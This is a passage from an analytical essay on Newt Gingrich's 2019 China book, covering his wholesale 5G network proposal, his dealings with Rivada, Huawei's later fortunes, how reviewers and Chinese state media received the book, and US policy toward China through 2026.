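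That was awkward for people who insisted that a wholesale network had nothing to do with nationalization. Brendan Carr, an FCC commissioner, had called Gingrich's plan "China-like." InsideSources' *Will Trump ‘Nationalize’ 5G Network On His Way Out White House Door?* reports that nineteen senators urged Trump in October 2020 to reject it as nationalization, and that a former commissioner, Robert McDowell, compared it to socialism. Gingrich accused the big carriers of "deliberately distorting" a plan for private companies to build the network with private money. Fierce Network's *Rivada* reports that Brian Carney of Rivada called the critics "vampire hunters" because they kept chasing something that didn't exist.

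Gingrich was right that his plan would not literally have nationalized 5G. The government already controls who may use the airwaves, and leasing them to a private builder doesn't make the network public property. Some of the confusion went back to a 2018 National Security Council memo about nationalizing 5G. A fairer complaint is that officials would have been picking one company for a very large role. Gingrich replied that the auctions had already produced a "government-created oligopoly," a remark that Campbell quotes to dispute in *'A government-mandated wholesale network won't win 5G'*.

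Some experts with no obvious stake in Gingrich's politics agreed with him about the oligopoly. Werbach (2019), a professor at the Wharton School, called the plan "politically expedient but still a great idea." He cited Peter Cramton, an economist who had helped more than a dozen countries design spectrum auctions and thought wholesale access was the best hope of breaking up the oligopoly. This is a respectable argument that the plan would make phone service cheaper in the United States, but not that it would beat Huawei, which is what Gingrich needed to show.

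### Gingrich and Rivada

The plan suited Rivada so well that people asked whether Gingrich was working for the company. Chris Christie, the former governor of New Jersey, hinted that he was on Brian Kilmeade's radio show in 2019. Gingrich went on the show and said he had "no financial ties with any company that's involved with 5G," Fox News Radio reported. He also told Kilmeade that he had nothing to do with Rivada.

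In April 2020 the Daily Caller News Foundation published an email that made this answer look doubtful. In November 2019, a month after the book came out, Ganley had complained to Gingrich about a former FCC staffer who was sharply critical of Rivada. Gingrich forwarded the complaint to an FCC official and asked if the official knew of the man's "contempt" for "us." The Daily Caller News Foundation took "us" to include Rivada. Gingrich denied that it meant he was coordinating with the company. He said he talked to Ganley regularly "because he is brilliant," had never advocated for Rivada, and was complaining about a dishonest staffer. Ganley said nobody at Rivada had ever had a commercial relationship with Gingrich.

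The word "us" proves little, because later in the same email Gingrich writes that Huawei is "kicking the stuffings out of us," where he plainly means Americans. The staffer had also mocked Gingrich personally. According to American Oversight, a watchdog group that obtained FCC records, one of the tweets Ganley complained about described a meeting at which "Newt came by to mansplain the issue."

The records matter more as evidence of his lobbying. Gingrich asked Ajit Pai, the FCC chairman, for a meeting in March 2019, apparently spoke to him in April, and kept writing. In one email he called 5G "the third great contest" for free civilization, after the Second World War and the Cold War. He copied Christensen, his co-author, on another. He pressed the regulator hard for a policy that would have suited Rivada, then passed along its chief executive's grievance. Nobody has produced evidence that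 Rivada paid him, but "nothing" does not accurately describe his dealings with the company.

Gingrich's quarrel with the big carriers also led him, in March 2020, to contrast Huawei's offers of medical equipment with AT&T's "handout" from taxpayers. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Gingrich Praise of Huawei is Dangerously Misguided* replied that Huawei itself had received as much as $75 billion in Chinese state support.

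### What happened to the plan

Nobody built the wholesale network. Trump rejected the idea of "leading through the government" in April 2019, with Pai beside him. Inside Towers' *Gingrich Still Waves the Flag For 5G Nationalization* (2019) reports that Gingrich predicted Trump would change his mind. For a few weeks in 2020, it looked as if he might. The Pentagon asked companies that September for ideas on sharing its spectrum. CNN then reported that the White House wanted to give Rivada a no-bid contract, and Ganley sued CNN for defamation. Pentagon officials spent a week insisting that they didn't want their own 5G network, according to i360Gov's *Talk of National 5G Plan from DoD Causes Confusion, Concern Among Lawmakers*, and Trump left office three months later.

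The Pentagon did work out a way for the military and private companies to share a band of mid-range frequencies, and the FCC auctioned the commercial rights for about $22 billion. Gingrich therefore got some of the frequencies he wanted, but through the system he wanted to replace. The biggest spender was AT&T, a company he blamed for America's lag.

### What happened to Huawei

By early 2020 only Australia had formally banned Huawei from its 5G networks, although New Zealand and Japan had effectively done so. Huawei claimed ninety 5G contracts, nearly half of them in Europe, and Britain had just decided to let it build parts of its networks.

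Britain reversed its position on Huawei in July 2020. The United States had just cut the company off from chips made with American technology, and British security officials concluded that they could no longer be confident about the equipment it would make without them. The government told carriers to remove Huawei from 5G by the end of 2027. Sweden banned it later in 2020, and Canada followed in 2022. India left it out of its 5G trials. In 2024, Germany and its carriers agreed that the carriers would remove Chinese parts from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026 and have longer to replace some software elsewhere. In Britain, at least, American chip restrictions led to the ban after American warnings had failed to, and cheaper spectrum played no part.

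Excluding Huawei hasn't made networks safe from China, either. Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation, got into major American phone companies that had little or no Huawei equipment. Foreign Affairs' *China Is Still Winning* (2025) cites the operation as proof of China's determination to get into American networks by any means.

Huawei has kept its lead in equipment. Sanger and Brooks put its share of the world market at about 29 percent in mid-2019. TelecomLead's *Huawei Achieves 41% Global Telecom Equipment Market Share Through Technology Leadership* cites Dell'Oro figures showing that it took a record 41 percent of revenue outside North America in 2025. The two shares can't be compared directly, because the second excludes North America, where Huawei sells almost nothing, but includes its huge home market. TelecomLead's *Telecom Network Market Rebounds to $215.8 bn in 2025* reports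 that MTN Consulting, which counts a much wider range of equipment and services, gives Huawei 17.8 percent worldwide and notes its declining presence in several countries.

Gingrich worried most about radio networks, where Huawei still ranked first in early 2026, ahead of Ericsson and Nokia, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro*. But Ericsson is the largest supplier outside China, according to TelecomTV's *RAN market stabilises at $35bn*. Huawei therefore owes much of its lead to Chinese customers, whom no American network could have won over.

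Huawei has also become China's most important designer of AI chips, a business that barely figured in the 2019 argument. After losing access to the best foreign factories, it turned to the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, whose methods are several years behind. Huawei's Ascend chips are individually weaker than Nvidia's best, so in 2025 it began selling a system that links 384 of them and uses far more electricity than a comparable Nvidia system. Supply limits Huawei more than chip performance does. A US Commerce Department official estimated in June 2025 that the company could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. Huawei scheduled a new generation, the Ascend 950, for 2026. Because Beijing restricts purchases from Nvidia, Huawei has a large domestic market for as many chips as it can make.

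## What does it ask of the United States, and how was it received?

### "Not China's Fault"

Gingrich thinks the United States could lose its contest with China because of weaknesses at home, such as those in its schools and laboratories. Keeping Huawei out of a phone network does not fix them. He lists these weaknesses in "Not China's Fault," the chapter just before his conclusion.

The first example in the passages Asia Times quotes is Gingrich's claim that 89 percent of Baltimore's eighth graders "couldn't pass their math exam" in 2017. The figure matches the city's result on that year's National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test on which 11 percent of Baltimore's eighth graders scored "proficient" or better. Baltimore did very badly, but the test has no passing score, and "proficient" is a demanding standard that only about a third of eighth graders nationwide reached.

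He also complains that too few Americans study math and science to fill the graduate schools, and that the government hasn't revived programs like the National Defense Education Act. Congress passed that law in 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. It paid for student loans, graduate fellowships and better teaching of science, math and foreign languages. His point about education is the most useful item on the list, because the country has already tried the remedy.

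Gingrich blames the defense bureaucracy for creating the "military-industrial complex" that President Eisenhower warned about. He blames NASA's bureaucracy and erratic funding for letting China catch up in space, where it made the first landing on the far side of the moon in January 2019. The Federalist finds his case on space compelling. It adds that all sixteen sectors the US government classes as critical infrastructure depend on GPS satellites, which are vulnerable to attack, while China, Russia and Iran have backup systems on the ground. This example fits the chapter's theme, since China isn't preventing Americans from building a backup.

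The weakest example is the "old, bureaucratic, entrenched" phone companies that had no global strategy for 5G during the eleven years Huawei spent working on it. AT&T and Verizon sell phone service, mostly to Americans, and buy their network equipment, so they never competed in Huawei's main business of selling that equipment. The American companies that did had already left the business. Lucent merged with France's Alcatel in 2006, and Motorola sold most of its network business to Nokia Siemens Networks in 2011.

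### The program

Gingrich concludes that "any gradual, incremental American response will simply fail." According to Asia Times, he wants a "deep resetting of American policy," new institutions, more investment in technology, new markets and broader alliances.

Gingrich expects the American government to be the main obstacle. In a passage quoted by The Federalist, he writes that the Founding Fathers had to mobilize a country with hardly any government, while today's leaders have "the largest entrenched bureaucratic structure in American history." He thinks rules, lawyers and interest groups would make mobilization much harder than it was on the eve of the Civil War (1860), the Second World War (1939) or the Cold War (1946). These domestic obstacles, he adds, "may be a bigger problem than the threat from China's communist system." He also worries that the Pentagon will spend much more while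 keeping its old habits, which he calls "war posturing."

The three mobilizations Gingrich appeals to all made the federal government bigger, which conflicts with his call for less bureaucracy. The response to Sputnik, for example, created NASA and the Pentagon's advanced research agency within a year. New institutions for competing with China would probably be federal agencies too, and would add bureaucracy of their own. To have both new institutions and less bureaucracy, Gingrich needs to say which existing agencies should go, but he doesn't do so in any of the passages that reviewers quote.

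The program is most precise about public opinion. A Goodreads reader reports that Gingrich ends with "three requirements that must be included in an American strategy" and quotes the first, a national dialogue involving every citizen until at least 70 percent of the country agrees that meeting the challenge of the Chinese dictatorship "is the key to our national survival." Neither this reader nor any published review gives the other two. Another reader lists three suggestions: a nonpartisan website to inform the public and Congress about the party's activities, bringing manufacturing home from China, and building a strong 5G network. These are probably not the same three, since the reader describes them as things Trump could do as president, and the website looks like a way to carry out the first requirement.

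Whether a poll reaches seventy percent depends a lot on the question. In a 2020 column for Gingrich's company, Aaron Kliegman cited a Pew poll in which 66 percent of Americans had an unfavorable opinion of China, the highest share since Pew began asking in 2005. That share later passed 80 percent. But disliking China is much easier than believing that national survival depends on meeting its challenge. In Pew's spring 2025 survey, 77 percent had an unfavorable view, but only a third called China an enemy.

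Gingrich also writes that the urgency needed to match China's military "cannot occur until" the public, the news media and Congress have debated the issue thoroughly. A debate with no end date is a strange way to begin if a gradual response is bound to fail, and a debate that must continue until 70 percent of people accept a particular answer is closer to a campaign. Townhall's *The Start of the Argument* (2019), a column by Gingrich's daughter, describes a gentler version in which citizens recognize a problem, debate it, form a consensus, mobilize and then act. She admits that this is inefficient but considers it the only way to succeed. Gingrich was more modest on his book tour, saying he hoped to "start a serious conversation," NTD reported.

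The wholesale 5G network is by far the most detailed remedy Gingrich has offered, though he set it out in articles and lobbying. At the University of Southern California, he said the government should protect American companies from Chinese buyouts, according to the Daily Trojan, and pointed to the National Basketball Association (NBA), which had just given in to Chinese pressure. But Congress had already strengthened the government's power to block foreign acquisitions in 2018, and a rule about buyouts would not have changed the NBA's response, because the league was protecting its business in China after a team executive tweeted support for protesters in Hong Kong. On infrastructure, Gingrich told the audience that taking Amtrak after riding a Japanese bullet train was "embarrassing," and blamed bureaucracy and regulation.

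Some sympathetic readers found few specifics in the book about what the United States should do. One on Goodreads thought it well researched but found only one concrete proposal, to prosecute Chinese hackers and spies. Another found it unclear how America was supposed to face its greatest threat.

### Reviews

Hachette's *Newt Gingrich* author page lists the book among his New York Times best sellers. But the published reviews are few and mostly sympathetic, and none appears to be by a specialist on China or technology. Publishers Weekly called his two earlier books about Trump "sycophantic" and "implausible," but its page *Books by Newt Gingrich and Complete Book Reviews* has no review of this one.

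The Asia Times reviewer most admired the book's criticism of the United States, calling it a "lengthy and incisive bill of indictment." The reviewer thinks Gingrich's "real passion" is for turning America around and that he gives only lip service to the administration's campaign against Huawei abroad.

The same reviewer says Gingrich's warning about Huawei "sounds overwrought" but thinks the danger is in some ways worse than he suggests, because digital markets tend to have one winner, as when Google beat AltaVista and VHS beat Betamax. This argument fits Facebook, which becomes more useful to each person as more people join, but it fits mobile networks much less well. A phone on an Ericsson network can call one on a Huawei network because both companies build to the same international standards, whereas a Betamax tape wouldn't play in a VHS machine. Huawei's size gives it lower costs and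 more money for research, but it hasn't made its rivals useless. The reviewer is less sympathetic to the warning that China may overwhelm Western civilization, which "seems overwrought" because the bigger danger is that Westerners lose interest in their own civilization.

The review's best criticism is that Gingrich leaves out immigration. It quotes Edward Dougherty, a professor at Texas A&M, who argued that a crash program in American research "will have to be staffed by Chinese, Indians and Iranians," because American universities produce too few engineers and have too few teachers to train more. The omission is serious because a child who gets better math lessons at thirteen won't finish a doctorate for about fifteen years, while a foreign graduate student can start work in a laboratory this fall. Anyone who thinks gradual change will fail should be especially interested in the faster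 option, even if some foreign researchers need security checks.

The Federalist calls the book "a comprehensive but accessible primer" and required reading. It praises the book's range, from the South China Sea to space, and the contrasting quotations from Trump and Xi that open chapters. The reviewer accepts nearly all of the argument, including that China is a harder opponent than the Soviet Union was at the start of the Cold War because its economy is closely tied to America's. The review also quotes the columnist David Goldman, who used Gingrich's list of American failings to argue for heavy spending on basic research, as under Reagan.

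Goodreads readers have been kind too. More than half of the book's 268 ratings there are five stars, although people who choose a book by Gingrich are likely to agree with him already. One dissenter called it partisan and inflammatory, "starting with the title," and said it worsened the division Gingrich complains about. A USC graduate made a similar objection after the talk there, telling the Daily Trojan that Republicans want to make China "the next Russia" because they do best with a foreign enemy. Neither criticism bears on whether Gingrich is right about China. But putting Trump's name first on the cover was a poor way to start building a 70 percent majority, since Trump won 46 percent of the vote in 2016.

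### Chinese state media

"Not China's Fault" was also received favorably in Beijing. On December 1, 2019, China Daily's website republished *Trump's 'xenophobia' against China, Chinese students and Huawei* (Azam, 2019), a commentary that had first appeared at CGTN, China's state broadcaster for foreign audiences. Azhar Azam, a business analyst, listed the examples of Baltimore, the defense bureaucracy and the phone companies, and asked why the Trump administration and Congress were "wailing about Beijing" if China was not responsible for these failures.

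Gingrich thinks that Americans caused their own weaknesses and that a dangerous rival is exploiting them. These beliefs are compatible, and the threat from the rival is why he considers it so urgent to fix the weaknesses. Azam calls him "a harsh China critic" who accuses Beijing of signing agreements and then cheating, but leaves out Gingrich's description of Huawei as part of a totalitarian campaign to put China at the center of human affairs.

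Azam's opening closely follows the wording of the Asia Times review but changes the meaning. The review says that Gingrich rejects the idea that China "inevitably must become a Western-style democracy." In Azam's version, Gingrich says that it won't become one, except perhaps in the distant future. Azam also has Gingrich praising Huawei for its hard work, in a passage that the review quotes as an attack on American phone companies. Finally, Azam gives $8 to $10 billion as China's total spending on wireless infrastructure, when it was the amount by which China had outspent the United States.

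Two days later, the state news agency Xinhua published *Blaming China cures no American illness* (2019). It quotes Gingrich more accurately and makes a better argument, that supply chains and automation caused most of the loss of American factory jobs. It then concludes that a "stable and prosperous China" suits America's long-term interests, which is close to the view Gingrich says he was wrong to hold. Xinhua's readers would not have learned that he was then touring the United States to talk about the camps in Xinjiang and the protests in Hong Kong. In October he had told a Washington audience that "the key challenge in China's image is China," The Daily Signal reported.

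### Gilder's case for trade

At COSM in 2021, George Gilder agreed with Gingrich that Americans had done much of the damage themselves. Mind Matters reports that he complained of bureaucracy, an obsession with climate change, and an "incredibly anti-industrial psychology" at universities. But Gilder wanted the United States and China to cooperate, while Gingrich wanted to decouple their economies.

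Gilder argued that American rules had made it nearly impossible to build things at home, so Chinese manufacturing had "bailed out the U.S. economy." He saw the two countries as natural partners because China had adopted American industrial standards, operating systems and design rules. He said people can emulate or envy those who outdo them, and he thought American hostility came from a sense of failure. He also credited China's success to a smaller government as a share of its economy. That comparison leaves out China's huge state-owned companies and the party's power over private ones. Gingrich had a good counterexample in Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who disappeared from public view for a time as Xi reined him in.

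Gingrich worried that trade gives Beijing power over Americans. He described Nike and the NBA as paying tribute to China. Events in 2025 support his concern about dependence. That April, China began requiring export licenses for several rare earth metals and the magnets made from them, and some carmakers soon had to stop production because they couldn't get magnets. Gilder could fairly reply that China did this in retaliation for new American tariffs. Both men would probably agree that the United States should make more of its own magnets, but they disagree about whether it should keep buying everything else from China.

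Gingrich and Gilder agreed that a war over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would cripple the United States. Gilder proposed making the island a free-trade zone through which Chinese goods could pass without tariffs. Gingrich offered no solution, and decoupling from China wouldn't provide one, because the United States would still depend on Taiwan for chips.

### Later American policy

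The closest match to Gingrich's first requirement, a national debate, came a year after the book, although the officials who spoke agreed with each other. Trump asked four senior officials to explain his China policy to the public, and the White House's *Trump on China* (2020) collected the speeches. It begins with the 2018 speech by Mike Pence that Gingrich had reprinted in his appendix.

The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. These restrictions amounted to decoupling in one industry, and they had support from both parties. But in December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. That decision is hard to reconcile with the book's picture of a struggle between two systems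 in which only one can succeed.

Gingrich wanted to revive the 1958 law, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 came closest to doing so. It provided about $53 billion for chip manufacturing and research and authorized large increases for the science agencies, but Congress later gave the agencies much less than the act had authorized. For 2026, Trump proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half and NASA's by about a quarter, but Congress rejected most of both cuts. Gingrich's complaint about erratic funding still applies, including to the Trump administration, which he supports.

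An essay published by the Reagan Foundation during Trump's second term shares Gingrich's emphasis on strength at home but gives up on consensus. It recommends "modest goals, tied to domestic renewal" and methods that can work "amid doubt and division." This advice is more practical than seeking consensus, since a willing administration could impose the chip controls without it.

In May 2026 Trump took a delegation of business leaders, many from chip and AI companies, to Beijing. Gingrich discussed the trip on a Gingrich 360 podcast with Weifeng Zhong of the America First Policy Institute, who argued that China's slowing economy and aging population made closer economic ties with the United States necessary. Soumaya Keynes and Chad Bown, who write about trade, told Fortune (2026) that the summit had left the main economic conflict unresolved. They also said that Washington still needed to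 study its rival more carefully, which is much what Gingrich had asked for in 2019.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. After meeting Xi again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Gingrich's program stresses mobilization and barely addresses such agreements. These agreements don't necessarily mean the rivalry is fading. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and remained enemies for decades.
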